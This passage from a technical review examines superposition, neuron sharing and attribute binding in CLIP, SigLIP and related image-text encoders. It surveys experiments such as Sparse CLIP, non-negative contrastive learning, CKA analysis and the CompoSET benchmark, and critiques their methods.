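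*Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that one concept can have different directions in image and text embeddings. Real encoders may therefore be described more accurately by two latents for "dog", one for images and one for text, than by a single shared latent, though the shared latent would be a useful simplification.

Both studies find that a few latents responding to only one kind of input have a disproportionate share of the energy. The studies disagree about how typical such latents are. Because they used different autoencoder designs and datasets, we can't attribute the whole disagreement to the alignment term.

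### CLIP features that resemble text features

Training on captions might also give an image encoder features that it would not learn from images alone. Cornet and colleagues looked for such features by comparing 21 image and text encoders, including CLIP, DFN, SigLIP 2, the vision-only DINOv2 and the language model BERT. They trained an autoencoder with the same settings on each layer they studied. The image encoders then processed photographs from COCO and the text encoders processed their captions, so a latent in an image encoder can be correlated with a latent in a text encoder.

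For each latent i in model A, they found its highest correlation $\rho_i$ with any latent in model B. The similarity of A to B is the average of these, weighted by each latent's total activation $S_i$:

$$\text{similarity}(A\to B) = \frac{\sum_i S_i\,\rho_i}{\sum_i S_i}$$

If A has two latents with correlations of 0.8 and 0.2, and the first is three times as active, the similarity is 0.65. The measure isn't symmetric, because B may contain everything in A and much more. The table gives values for the last layer of the Large models.

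| From | To CLIP's image encoder | To DINOv2 | To CLIP's text encoder | To BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's image encoder | – | 0.208 | 0.220 | 0.203 |
| SigLIP 2's image encoder | 0.320 | 0.236 | 0.274 | 0.249 |
| DINOv2 | 0.270 | – | 0.254 | 0.216 |

On average, CLIP's image features are no closer to text features than DINOv2's are. DINOv2 was trained without captions, yet its similarity to CLIP's text encoder is 0.254, compared with 0.220 for CLIP's own image encoder. Any effect of captions must therefore be limited to particular features.

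Cornet and colleagues ranked CLIP's 8,192 image latents to find those it shares with language models but not with vision-only models. Latents ranked high if they were active often or strongly and correlated well with a latent in each of two language models (BERT and DeBERTa) but poorly with every latent in three vision-only models. The top 1%, or 81 latents, included ones for children in particular situations, rooms of a house, types of vehicle, old photographs, and pets doing unusual things such as wearing ties. They got a similar list when they looked for latents that CLIP shares with SigLIP 2 and DFN but not with the vision-only models. One latent on that list responded to horses, skis, bicycles, surfboards and jet skis, all of which people "ride".

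The "ride" latent is the best example of what captions could add, because the objects look different but share a verb. This is similar to the proposed effect of the word "bat", except that "ride" has much the same meaning each time. The two lists shared 16 latents, while two random sets of 81 would be expected to share fewer than one. But the lists would overlap even without an effect of language, because both rankings favour active latents and penalise resemblance to the same three vision-only models.

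MambaVision, DINOv2 and the ViT classifier also learned from different images than CLIP did. MambaVision and ViT were trained on versions of ImageNet, and DINOv2 on its own dataset. The three models might lack a feature for birthday parties because their training data contained few images of such parties. Testing whether captions create these features would require a vision-only encoder trained on the same images as CLIP.

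The choice of probe data also has a large effect. For the Large models, the average last-layer similarity from image encoders to text encoders was 0.213 on COCO, 0.119 on a sample of LAION and 0.133 on pictures of flowers. Cornet and colleagues suggest that captions scraped from the web describe their images less well than COCO's do. With the same encoders, switching from COCO to either of the other datasets lowered the average by at least 0.08, which is more than the 0.054 difference between SigLIP 2 and CLIP in similarity to CLIP's text encoder.

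### Dimensions that recur across 162 models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, examined which properties recur across 162 vision models, several of them versions of CLIP. They ran the same 22,248 photographs of objects through every model and calculated how similar each model's representations were for every pair of photographs. They then decomposed each model's similarities into 50 non-negative dimensions. Each dimension assigns a number to every photograph, and the photographs with high values might all show animals or share a colour.

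A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its best counterpart in each other model, corrected for chance using shuffled images. Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, while repeating the analysis on the same model gave agreement of about 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions differ considerably between models. The most universal dimensions were also much easier to interpret. People found no common theme in 4% of them, compared with 78% of the least universal ones.

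Mahner and colleagues compared seven CLIP ViT-L/14 models with the same loss and architecture but trained on different web datasets. Average universality varied less across these seven than within random sets of seven models from the full collection (p = 0.009). The seven may still have had different dimensions, because two models can have equal averages when one shares its animal dimensions with other models and the other shares its food dimensions.

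The training objective had no clear effect on universality in nine models trained on the same images with CLIP's loss, a purely visual loss or both. A sample this small can rule out only a large effect. Mahner and colleagues' method starts from similarities between images, so it can't detect which features share neurons. They acknowledge that it can't recover features in superposition.

### Why neurons can differ when features do not

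A more direct comparison would match the neurons of two encoders and measure how well they agree, but superposition makes the result hard to interpret. For example, two small models could each represent red, green, blue and yellow with only two neurons. The neurons' activations can be negative, as in the earlier toy calculations.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | red − green | blue − yellow |
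| Model B | red − blue | green − yellow |

Both models can recover any colour that appears alone. But if the colours are uncorrelated and vary equally, each neuron in A has a correlation of only 0.5 with its best match in the other model, because the two neurons share one of their two colours. Comparing the models neuron by neuron would make them look only half alike, although they represent exactly the same features.

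Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, show that if one model has a separate neuron for each feature and the other mixes n features equally in each neuron, matched neurons have a correlation of $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.58 with three features per neuron. This doesn't require more features than neurons. For example, rotating two perpendicular features by 45 degrees produces a correlation of 0.71 with the unrotated neurons. A low correlation therefore shows that two models arrange their features differently, but not that either uses superposition.

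Measures that ignore rotation don't solve the problem. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), for example, compares two models' tables of similarities between images. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, show what it measures when each model's activations are a linear mixture Az of the same feature values z. If the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, then with many images

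$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(G_A G_B)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(G_A^2)\,\mathrm{Tr}(G_B^2)}}, \qquad G = A^\top A$$

Each entry of G is the inner product of two feature directions, so CKA depends on which features overlap. Red overlaps with green in model A above and with blue in model B. The numerator is 4 and the denominator is 8, so CKA is 0.5. A linear regression that predicts one model's neurons from the other's also explains exactly half of the variance.

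Suppose two larger models have four neurons each, with one colour per neuron. The first represents red, green, blue and yellow, while the second has orange in place of yellow. They share only three colours, fewer than the smaller pair, but their CKA of 0.75 is higher because neither model has to compress its features. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations where two models shared 70% or more of 1,000 features.

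Superposition can greatly lower the CKA between two models that have identical features. If both models represent the same n features in random directions in m dimensions, the expected CKA is about m/(m + n), which is about 0.09 for 3,072 neurons and 30,720 features. Real encoders should score higher, because training on similar data can lead them to similar arrangements, and a few very common features may dominate the measure. Still, if SigLIP and CLIP compressed their features to different degrees, that alone could make either one look more or less similar to a third encoder.

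### Models that differ only in their seed

To check whether different arrangements arise in practice, Longon and colleagues trained pairs of toy models to represent 64 features with 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The models in each pair had the same data and loss and differed only in their random starting weights. Each hidden neuron had a ReLU, so the axes were not arbitrary, unlike those in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues.

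For features that both models represented, almost every neuron's best match in the other model had a correlation below 0.5. When Longon and colleagues replaced the neurons with latents from sparse autoencoders, the match rose sharply for models with 16 or 32 neurons and approached 1 for the largest pair of models, which represented nearly all 64 features. It fell for models with eight neurons, perhaps because those two models shared few features. Autoencoders with random weights controlled for the effect of simply having more and sparser units.

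The experiment was repeated on pairs of ImageNet classifiers trained with different seeds. In the vision transformer, latents matched better between the two models than the original coordinates did at both depths tested. In ResNet-50, latents matched better in the deep layer but worse in the intermediate one. The transformer's "neurons" were MLP outputs, whose axes are largely arbitrary, so they could differ between runs even without superposition.

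The toy result matters most for comparing CLIP and SigLIP because it shows that two training runs with the same loss can represent the same features with quite different sets of shared neurons. If "red" and "square" share neurons in CLIP but not in SigLIP, the difference could therefore come from the random seeds alone.

### CLIP and DINO

Liu and colleagues tested their theory on CLIP and DINO, a predecessor of DINOv2 that learned from images without captions. They collected activations for 50,000 ImageNet photographs and used linear regression to predict one layer's activations from another's. They then repeated the prediction from sparse latents instead of the original activations. The latents gave better predictions for most pairs of layers. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks share features but arrange them differently.

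However, the way they trained the autoencoders could also explain the result. They trained two autoencoders together for every pair of layers, and each one's latents had to reconstruct the other layer's activations as well as their own. The latents had therefore already learned to predict the target. They were also nonlinear and twice as numerous as the original coordinates, which gives them an advantage over a linear prediction from the raw activations. A control with random autoencoders, like the one in the toy experiment, would not remove the advantage from training, because random latents are not trained on the target. A better control would train a nonlinear network of the same size to make the prediction, without any sparsity.

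Liu and colleagues report 630 pairs of layers, but many of these probably don't compare CLIP with DINO. If each model has 12 layers, two kinds of activation from each CLIP layer and one from each DINO layer give 36 sets, which form exactly 630 pairs. Only 288 of those would compare CLIP with DINO, and the rest would compare a model with itself. The result is consistent with superposition in CLIP, but it doesn't show how much there is or whether DINO has less.

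### Neuron sharing against a noise floor

No published study appears to have measured neuron sharing in several image-text encoders and compared the differences with a noise floor, such as the variation between training seeds. The closest study, *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025), covers a single image classifier. It introduces an index that is high when the images that most activate a neuron fall into separate groups, the groups correspond to different class labels, and different words describe them. It uses a comparison with randomised data to guard against groups that arise by chance.

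In ResNet-50, the polysemanticity index separated real neurons from randomised ones and was higher in deeper layers. Swapping image patches confirmed that the groups identified with the index affected the neuron's response. In CLIP, the Spider-Man neuron would probably score as polysemantic, because spiders and men in red costumes look different and have different names. An encoder that learned more themes like Spider-Man from its captions could therefore score higher than one that combined unrelated features. A comparison of CLIP and SigLIP would need to separate these two cases.

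## Experiments that change only the training

Published encoders differ in data, architecture and optimiser settings as well as in their losses. To isolate the effect of the loss, researchers have to train encoders themselves and change one part of the setup at a time. The table lists five experiments that come close to this. None of them measured superposition or the sharing of hidden neurons, so they give only indirect evidence about how training affects either.

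| What changed | Encoder and data | Runs per condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's or DINO's training | ViT-B/16, 10 million images | 1 | Image similarities, accuracy |
| Softmax or sigmoid loss | ViT-B/32, 400 million pairs | 1 | Where in an image the class can be read |
| Class labels or captions | ViT-B/16, 11,788 bird photographs | 3 | Saliency maps |
| Non-negative embedding, images only | Small image datasets | 3 | Sparsity and separation of coordinates |
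| Non-negative and wider CLIP embedding | ViT-L/14, 2.2 billion pairs | 1 | Accuracy, sparsity, coherence of coordinates |

### CLIP and DINO on the same images

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP and DINO from scratch on the same 10 million images from DataComp, a public collection of captioned web images. (A different Liu led the earlier comparison of CLIP and DINO by linear regression.) Both encoders had the same architecture and trained for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, with the same optimiser and learning rate. CLIP learned to match images with captions, while DINO learned, without captions, to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image.

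The two encoders were about equally good at general classification. Linear probes on ImageNet reached 65.8% with CLIP and 66.4% with DINO. CLIP was far better at distinguishing car models (74.7% against 54.1%) and better at distinguishing bird species (52.3% against 43.0%), while DINO was slightly better at flowers. Web captions often name a car's model, which may explain why the gap was largest for cars.

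To see what each encoder responds to, Liu and colleagues searched for pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.8 in one encoder and below 0.5 in the other. The pairs that CLIP placed close together tended to show the same kind of object or contain the same text, even when their styles differed, while DINO's tended to share colours and visual style.

They then compared the encoders on two small sets of test images. Images of different letters and digits had an average similarity of 0.713 in CLIP and 0.877 in DINO, so CLIP separated them more. For patterns such as grids and dots, the average was 0.497 in CLIP and 0.478 in DINO, a gap too small to interpret with one training run per encoder. The gap for letters and digits is larger, but these characters also differ in shape, so CLIP may be responding to shape alone. To show that CLIP responds to the letter itself, they would need to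 test images of the same letter in several fonts and find that CLIP places them closer together than images of different letters.

These encoders would help test whether captions create features such as the "ride" latent that Cornet and colleagues found, because both learned from the same images. But the encoders also differ in their loss, so the test would also need an encoder that learns from images alone with a contrastive loss.

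In the same study, Liu and colleagues trained another CLIP encoder with the sigmoid loss in place of the softmax loss. They connected each encoder to a language model using LLaVA-1.5, a system that answers questions about images. Average accuracy over 20 sets of questions was 41.4% with the softmax loss and 40.8% with the sigmoid loss.

A gap of 0.6 points between single runs is weak evidence of a difference. The researchers also tested many checkpoints of each system and reported the best score on the same questions, which adds noise. For comparison, replacing the language model widened the gap between CLIP and DINO from 0.7 to 2.0 points with the same image encoders.

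We could infer little about neuron sharing even from a reliable tie in accuracy, because the connection between the encoder and the language model starts with a linear map, which can undo any rotation of the encoder's output.

### The two losses on LAION-400M

*The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) studies patch decoding, which treats the vector at each image patch as if it were the class token. For a photograph of a dog, the method applies CLIP's final linear map to every patch vector and scores each result by its similarity to the embedding of "a photo of a dog". In CLIP, the background patches usually score higher than the patches that show the dog.

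Schaffer and colleagues measured the percentage of images in which the object's patches score higher on average than the background. They call a model aligned if this percentage is at least 66.7%, and inverted if it is below 33.3%. Most image classifiers they tested were aligned, several above 98%, while all the contrastive encoders were inverted.

To test whether the softmax loss causes the inversion, the researchers needed an encoder trained with the sigmoid loss. Published SigLIP models have no class token, so the researchers trained a ViT-B/32 that has one. It saw the 400 million pairs of LAION-400M 32 times, or about 13 billion pairs counting repeats. An existing softmax model with the same architecture and training set saw about the same number of pairs.

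The percentage was 22.5% for the sigmoid model and 5.7% for the softmax model. Both count as inverted, so the effect doesn't require the softmax loss, but the choice of loss may influence how strong it is. Chance variation between runs seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the percentages in a set of 29 softmax models with various sizes and training sets ranged only from 2.0% to 13.8%.

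Two details weaken the case for an effect of the loss. The main results come from the second-to-last layer, but in the last layer the sigmoid model's percentage fell to 14.6%, and several softmax models had similar or higher values, up to 16.8%. The researchers attribute any difference between the two models to the loss, but they also used weight decay and Adam settings that Zhai and colleagues had chosen to keep sigmoid training stable, and these settings could also have contributed.

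Patch decoding shows where in an image the encoder's information about a class can be read with one particular linear map. It doesn't show how many features a layer represents or whether they share neurons. Schaffer and colleagues prove that its results can change even when the output doesn't. In their toy transformer, a number α controls how strongly attention copies patch information into the class token, and the other weights can compensate for its value. The class token then gives identical answers for α = 1 and α = −1, so a loss that depends only on the answers is the same for both. But the object's patches score above the background when α = 1 and below it when α = −1.

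The researchers have released the weights of their sigmoid model, and the softmax models are also public, so anyone could compare neuron sharing between the two types without further training.

### Class labels and captions

In *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, Kibria and Lafond (2026) compared two kinds of training on CUB-200, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They started with a ViT-B/16 already trained to classify ImageNet images, then trained one copy to name the species and another with GPT-2, a language model, to write captions. Afterward, they trained both copies as species classifiers with the same settings, using three seeds per condition.

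Average accuracy was 85.7% after training on labels and 84.7% after training on captions. The two versions differed more in their saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributes to the answer. The background's share of saliency was 69% for the label version and 61% for the caption version with one mapping method, and 61% and 56% with another. The caption version also put slightly more weight on body parts such as the beak and wings, and its confidence fell faster when the researchers covered the most salient regions.

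Kibria and Lafond report extremely small p-values, some below $10^{-308}$, calculated from 8,646 comparisons. These are the same 2,882 test images counted once for each of three seeds, but the sample for the effect of the training method is only three runs per condition. The direction of the effect was consistent, with the background's share lower for the caption version in every seed.

The lack of background descriptions in the bird captions might explain part of this result, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. The captions describe features such as "a black beak" and leave out both the species and the background, so training on them does little to make an encoder represent the background. But in a second experiment, which used photographs of pets with captions that also described the surroundings, the background's share still fell, from 53% to 48% with the first method.

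The results also depend on the model and the saliency method. In a larger ViT-L/16, the background's share fell from 65% to 59% with one method but only from 68.7% to 68.0% with the other. Because GPT-2 learned to predict words rather than match captions to images, the experiment is better evidence about the captioning loss that SigLIP 2 adds than about the contrastive losses of CLIP and SigLIP. Saliency maps show which regions matter, but two encoders could rely on the same regions and represent them with very different sets of shared neurons.

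### How a sign constraint fixes the axes

A more direct approach is to change training to favor embeddings whose individual coordinates carry separate meanings. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* by adding a ReLU at the end of the network, which makes every coordinate of the embedding zero or positive. They kept the contrastive loss.

Ordinary contrastive losses don't change when all embeddings rotate together, so they don't favor any particular coordinate axes. Requiring embeddings to be non-negative can remove this freedom. Suppose all dogs have the embedding (1, 0) and all buses (0, 1). A rotation by 45 degrees turns these into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the second breaks the constraint. Swapping the two coordinates is the only rearrangement that keeps both vectors non-negative and perpendicular.

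The same argument works for more categories. The dot product of two non-negative vectors is a sum of non-negative terms, so it can be zero only if no coordinate is active in both vectors. If the loss pushes the similarity between dogs and buses to zero, their embeddings must use different coordinates. With ordinary embeddings, positive and negative terms can cancel, so dogs and buses can share every coordinate and still have zero similarity.

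Wang and colleagues prove a more general result for the spectral contrastive loss. They assume that each image belongs to one or more hidden categories, and that the two altered views that form a training pair come independently from the same category. If the embedding has one coordinate per category, the following solution minimises the loss:

$$\phi_c(x) = \frac{P(c\mid x)}{\sqrt{P(c)}}$$

Here P(c) is the overall frequency of category c, and P(c | x) is the probability that image x belongs to it. If dogs and buses are equally common, a clear picture of a dog has the embedding (1.41, 0). A picture that is equally likely to belong to either category has the embedding (0.71, 0.71).

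This solution is unique, apart from the order of the coordinates, if every category has at least one image that belongs to it alone. Without such images, other solutions are possible. Suppose every image has a probability between 30% and 70% of being a dog. All embeddings then lie at least 23 degrees from either axis, so they can rotate by up to 23 degrees without any coordinate becoming negative. After such a rotation, each coordinate would mix the two categories.

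In experiments with image-only encoders, about 90% of the coordinates were zero for any given image. Wang and colleagues also measured how much information about the image each coordinate has that the others lack. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the average for the top 100 coordinates rose from 0.69 to 3.87 on their scale. The average over all coordinates barely changed, from 0.47 to 0.48, so the benefit was limited to some of them. These are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of 0.04 or less.

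When the researchers kept a random quarter of the 2,048 coordinates, the ordinary encoder's classification accuracy fell only from 66.8% to 66.2%, as one would expect if its information were spread across all the coordinates. The non-negative encoder's accuracy fell from 68.9% to 64.3% with a random quarter, but stayed at 68.9% when they kept the quarter with the highest average activity.

The theorem assumes enough coordinates for every category, so it doesn't cover superposition. With fewer coordinates, the sign constraint makes superposition harder. The triangle of red, green and blue needs 120-degree angles, but two non-negative vectors can be at most 90 degrees apart. The best arrangement of three such vectors in a plane puts them at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, and the middle one has an inner product of 0.71 with each of the others. This interference is larger than the triangle's, and a ReLU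 alone can't remove it because it is positive.

### Sparse CLIP

Wang and colleagues extended their theory to CLIP but didn't train an image-text encoder. Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained one in *Sparse CLIP*, adding a ReLU to the image and text embeddings and making both much wider. In small tests with 15 million pairs, the ReLU lowered accuracy at the original width but raised it at a large enough width. Widening the embedding without a ReLU didn't help. Both results fit the argument that non-negative features need more dimensions.

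The researchers also tried two methods used in sparse autoencoders, a penalty on the sum of activations and a TopK rule. Both made the embeddings sparse from the start of training and led to lower accuracy than the ReLU, which made them sparse gradually. The researchers suggest that early sparsity limits what the encoder can learn.

The full-scale models used a ViT-L/14 trained on 2.2 billion pairs, with embeddings of 55,296 coordinates, 72 times the usual 768. Qin and colleagues trained two versions with different caps on the multiplier t, because they had found that a lower cap leaves fewer coordinates active. Retrieval in the table is the percentage of COCO searches that ranked the correct match first.

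| | Ordinary CLIP | Sparse, t ≤ 50 | Sparse, t ≤ 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of coordinates active | 100% | 0.66% | 0.47% |
| ImageNet accuracy | 78.0% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| Average of six general classification tests | 75.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Finding an image from its caption | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41.8% |
| Finding a caption from its image | 62.7% | 59.9% | 57.0% |

Classification accuracy hardly changed, but retrieval got worse, especially in the sparser model. Qin and colleagues suspect that sparse embeddings concentrate on the main subject of an image, whereas COCO captions often mention several things. The wider final map also gives the image encoder 14% more parameters, which the researchers accept might explain some of the accuracy. The small tests make this less likely, since a wider embedding without a ReLU brought no improvement.

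They measured how interpretable the coordinates are by using OpenAI's CLIP to calculate the average similarity between images that activate the same coordinate. On web images, the score was 0.557 for the sparser model and 0.509 for a published sparse autoencoder, compared with 0.422 for the image collection as a whole. On ImageNet, the scores were 0.559, 0.519 and 0.485, in the same order. The autoencoder came from a smaller CLIP model, so the difference between the two models' scores could reflect the quality of the encoder as well as the method of producing sparse features. An autoencoder trained on the ordinary ViT-L/14 from the same study would have been a better comparison.

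Most coordinates in Sparse CLIP respond to both images and text, whereas Papadimitriou and colleagues found that nearly all the activity in their autoencoders came from latents that respond to only one of the two. The sign constraint explains part of this difference. An image and its caption can have a similarity above zero only if at least one coordinate is active in both, so training has to produce shared coordinates. Finding them in Sparse CLIP is therefore not evidence that ordinary CLIP has the same shared features in hidden form.

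### How coordinates change during training

Sparse CLIP's coordinates can be interpreted without an autoencoder, so Qin and colleagues could track them through training. They compared checkpoints at 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of the run. Most coordinates already responded to both images and text at the first checkpoint, but some later changed meaning.

One coordinate first responded to red fruit and a mixture of animals, then to rose hips, and finally to both rose hips and the dog rose. The final two meanings are related because rose hips are the fruit of the rose. This resembles Cammarata's account of neurons that start with one meaning and acquire related ones.

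Other coordinates switched from one meaning to another. One responded first to goatee beards, then to the actor Ryan Gosling and finally to the footballer David Beckham. Another coordinate began to represent Gosling at about the time this one switched to Beckham. If a coordinate drops its old meaning whenever it acquires a new one, these changes won't make it polysemantic.

The study does not report how often either pattern occurs, and its examples come from one training run. They also concern only the final embedding, where the ReLU acts directly. The hidden neurons in the MLPs have no new constraint, so they may share features as much as before. Comparing hidden neurons in the ordinary and sparse models would show whether encouraging separate coordinates at the output also affects the layers below.

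### Changing the data while keeping the loss

The clearest experiment on data uses artificial images. Schaffer and colleagues placed a small square "object" at a random position in each noise image and replaced the caption with a vector related to the object. They trained small vision transformers with CLIP's loss on 81 versions of this dataset, with three seeds each. Of the 243 runs, 232 converged.

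The strength of the background noise had the largest effect on patch decoding. When the object's pixel values varied about as much as the background's, object patches usually scored higher than background patches. When the object's values varied much more or much less than the background's, most models were inverted. Changing the data can therefore reverse the direction of patch decoding even when the loss and architecture stay the same. On one version of the dataset, however, the three seeds produced an aligned model, an inverted model and one in between.

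The 29 softmax models mentioned earlier provide some evidence about the effect of dataset size on real data, with one run for each combination of settings. In ViT-B/16 models trained on 34 billion pairs, counting repeats, the percentage of aligned images was 7.0% with a dataset of 80 million pairs, 3.5% with 400 million and 2.2% with 2 billion. In ViT-B/32 models trained on 3 billion pairs, the percentages were 9.7%, 9.4% and 11.3%, which shows no such decline. Dataset size also changes how often each pair repeats, since a run of 34 billion pairs goes through the smallest dataset about 425 times and the largest only 17 times. Repetition could therefore matter as much as the variety of images.

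These experiments don't vary caption detail, concept frequency or co-occurrence separately. The bird and pet experiments used captions with different kinds of detail, but they also used different animals. A cleaner test would train two encoders on the same photographs, one with captions such as "a dog" and the other with captions such as "a dog in the snow beside a red fence". If a feature matters to the loss only when it helps identify the right caption, the second encoder should represent snow and fences more accurately. It would then have more features to fit into layers of the same size, so those features might share neurons more.

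The horse and saddle experiment proposed earlier would test co-occurrence while keeping the frequency of each object constant. To test frequency alone, the experimenter could vary only the number of images that show saddles without horses. The prediction that co-occurring features have more similar directions comes from toy models trained to reconstruct their inputs, and it could fail in an encoder trained to match images with captions.

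### An experiment that would isolate the loss

An experiment on the two losses could combine the best parts of these designs. Both encoders would use a class token, as in the study by Schaffer and colleagues, and train on the same pairs in the same order and batches. If one optimiser setting works well for both losses, both encoders should use it. Otherwise, the experimenter should train encoders with each loss under both settings to estimate the optimiser's effect separately.

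A difference in sharing between the losses could also come from their values of the multiplier t. In Sparse CLIP, lowering the cap on t from 50 to 40 reduced the number of active coordinates by 29%. CLIP caps t at 100, while a SigLIP 2 model learned a value of about 118. Training a third group of encoders with the softmax loss, but with t fixed at the value that the sigmoid runs reach, would test whether t explains the difference.

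Each group needs at least four seeds for a permutation test to reach significance, which is feasible at a small scale. Liu and colleagues trained their encoders on four GPUs over three days. If each encoder takes that long, the 12 encoders in this experiment would take 36 days on the same hardware.

The main measure could be neuron sharing, calculated as the overlap between the hidden neurons that respond most to a colour and those that respond most to a shape, averaged over all colour-shape pairs and compared with the overlap for shuffled labels. The experimenter should specify the layer and the images before training starts. To measure superposition as well, the experimenter could train sparse autoencoders on the same layer and compare the effective number of features at equal reconstruction error.

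Finally, the experimenter should save checkpoints throughout training, because features can change until late in a run and encoders trained with different losses may learn at different speeds. Suppose the sigmoid encoders have more shared neurons at the end of training, but the two groups have the same number at checkpoints with equal accuracy. The loss would then have affected how quickly the encoders learn, and the difference in sharing might disappear with longer training.

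## Whether shared neurons affect what the encoder does

Overlapping features interfere with each other, but the interference may be too small to change an encoder's output. The most commonly claimed harm is to binding, which means representing which attribute belongs to which object. Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni attributed CLIP's difficulties with binding to superposition, based on a weak correlation. Stronger evidence comes from research on why binding fails, and from experiments that change an encoder's activations or its training.

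### Why a swapped caption can score the same

When CLIP is shown an image of a red square and a green circle, it may score the caption "a green square and a red circle" almost as high as the correct one. The two captions contain the same words. If an encoder represents a scene by adding one vector for each attribute, the scenes they describe get the same total.

| Scene | One neuron each for red, green, square and circle | Colour multiplied by shape |
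|---|---|---|
| Red square, green circle | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Green square, red circle | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (2, −2) |

In the middle column, every feature has its own neuron and no directions overlap, but the encoder has lost the pairing. The last column represents red and square as (1, 1), and green and circle as (1, −1). It multiplies each object's colour and shape coordinate by coordinate, then adds the objects. The two scenes are now perpendicular, although all four features affect the second neuron. (Two dimensions are too few for a complete code, since a red square alone and a green circle alone both become (1, 1).)

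So shared neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for binding to fail. Attributing CLIP's errors to superposition requires evidence that shared neurons contribute to them beyond the effect of adding attributes together.

### Current scores

*CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) tested 22 image-text encoders on pairs of generated images that differ in one detail, such as the colour of a tin. The benchmark has 1,776 of these edits across 80 scenes, with a caption for each image, and an edit changes only 8% of the pixels on average. An encoder passes an edit if both correct image-caption pairs have a higher similarity than both incorrect ones. Random similarities would pass 16.7% of the time, because 4 of the 24 possible orders of the four similarities meet this condition.

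| Encoder | Edits passed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 SO400M/14 | 13.9% | 12.3–15.5% |
| DreamLIP B/16 | 13.7% | 12.1–15.3% |
| SigLIP B/16 | 10.2% | 8.8–11.6% |
| OpenCLIP B/16 | 7.8% | 6.6–9.0% |
| NegCLIP B/32 | 7.0% | 5.8–8.2% |
| CLIP B/32 | 4.4% | 3.4–5.4% |

Delisle and Perona give the interval for SigLIP 2, and the others come from the usual formula for 1,776 independent edits. When they resampled whole scenes, the upper limit was still below 16.7% for all 22 encoders. The images show the differences, since the generative model Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 42.5% of a sample of 200 edits when asked to choose between options.

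SigLIP scored higher than OpenCLIP at the same size, but the two differ in more than their losses.

The clearest evidence about binding comes from comparing two kinds of edit. When one object changed colour, the 22 encoders passed between 17.2% and 52.4% of the edits. When two objects exchanged colours, 21 of them passed at most 5.8%. The exception, DreamLIP, passed 18.6%. It is trained on detailed captions and matches each image with several short pieces of its caption. DreamLIP's score is well above the others, but the benchmark has only 104 colour exchanges, so the score is indistinguishable from chance.

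Delisle and Perona conclude from the very low scores that encoders systematically favour the wrong pairing. A simpler explanation is that an encoder favours one of the captions whatever the image shows. Take these invented similarities:

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Image 2 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

Both images have a higher similarity to caption 2, so the encoder fails. But the correct pairs add up to 0.63 and the incorrect ones to 0.60, so the encoder does have some information about the pairing. Write $x_1, x_2$ for the image vectors and $y_1, y_2$ for the caption vectors. The difference between the sums is

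$$(x_1-x_2)\cdot(y_1-y_2)$$

An encoder without binding should get a positive value about half the time, and an encoder that reverses the pairing should get a positive value less often than that. Delisle and Perona found a fixed preference of this kind in an older benchmark. CLIP B/32 chose the right caption for 92.2% of images showing one object on another, but for only 22.3% of images showing one object under another.

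### Room, reward and code

If superposition caused the binding errors, more dimensions should help. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, argues that a lack of dimensions is not the obstacle. Lo proves that for scenes of k objects, vectors with as few as 2k dimensions can rank every correct caption above every incorrect one, including swapped ones. The proof shows that such vectors exist, but not that training will find them or that the margins will be large.

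Lo places much of the blame on the training objective. A caption with swapped attributes rarely appears in the same batch as the original, so an encoder that ignores pairings rarely pays for it. Let π be the fraction of wrong captions that are deliberate swaps, and $\pi_{\text{impl}}$ the fraction of randomly drawn captions that happen to contain the same objects and attributes. Ignoring the pairing raises the average loss by at most

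$$(\pi+\pi_{\text{impl}})\log 2$$

plus a term that is tiny when unrelated captions are easy to tell apart. If one wrong caption in 10,000 has the same objects and attributes, the bound is about 0.00007.

This theorem assumes one wrong caption per image, whereas CLIP uses 32,767. If one caption in a million is a swap of a given caption, about 3% of images will have such a swap in their batch. The reward for binding in CLIP could therefore be larger than the formula gives, but it would still come from few examples.

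Lo also measured how far apart 18 text encoders place swapped captions. As a neutral reference, Lo used a caption that lists the objects and colours without pairing them. If two captions each have a cosine similarity of at least 1 − δ to the reference, the distance between them can't exceed $2\sqrt{2\delta}$, which is 0.4 for δ = 0.02. The measured distances were only about 25–35% of the limit, so the encoders could place swapped captions about three times as far apart without moving either one further from the reference.

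The distance between the caption vectors also limits how differently any image can score them. On SugarCrepe, a benchmark of correct and altered captions, accuracy was higher for the kinds of alteration that moved the caption vector further, with a correlation of 0.99. This correlation comes from a handful of categories, and a replaced word may be easier to detect than swapped words for other reasons, so it doesn't establish that distance determines accuracy.

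Interference does matter in Lo's analysis of nested phrases. Lo considers codes that combine b parts at each level and scale the result to length 1. A swap at the bottom of D levels changes the final similarity by $2b^{-D}$. With two parts per level, that is 0.5 after two levels and 0.25 after three. In 512 dimensions, Lo's threshold for telling a real change from the overlap among random vectors is $10/\sqrt{512}$, or 0.44, so only two levels are readable. This limit applies only to codes built this way, and it doesn't explain why encoders fail with two simple objects. Lo also leaves one step open in the proof for a finite number of dimensions.

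### How much binding information CLIP's image vector holds

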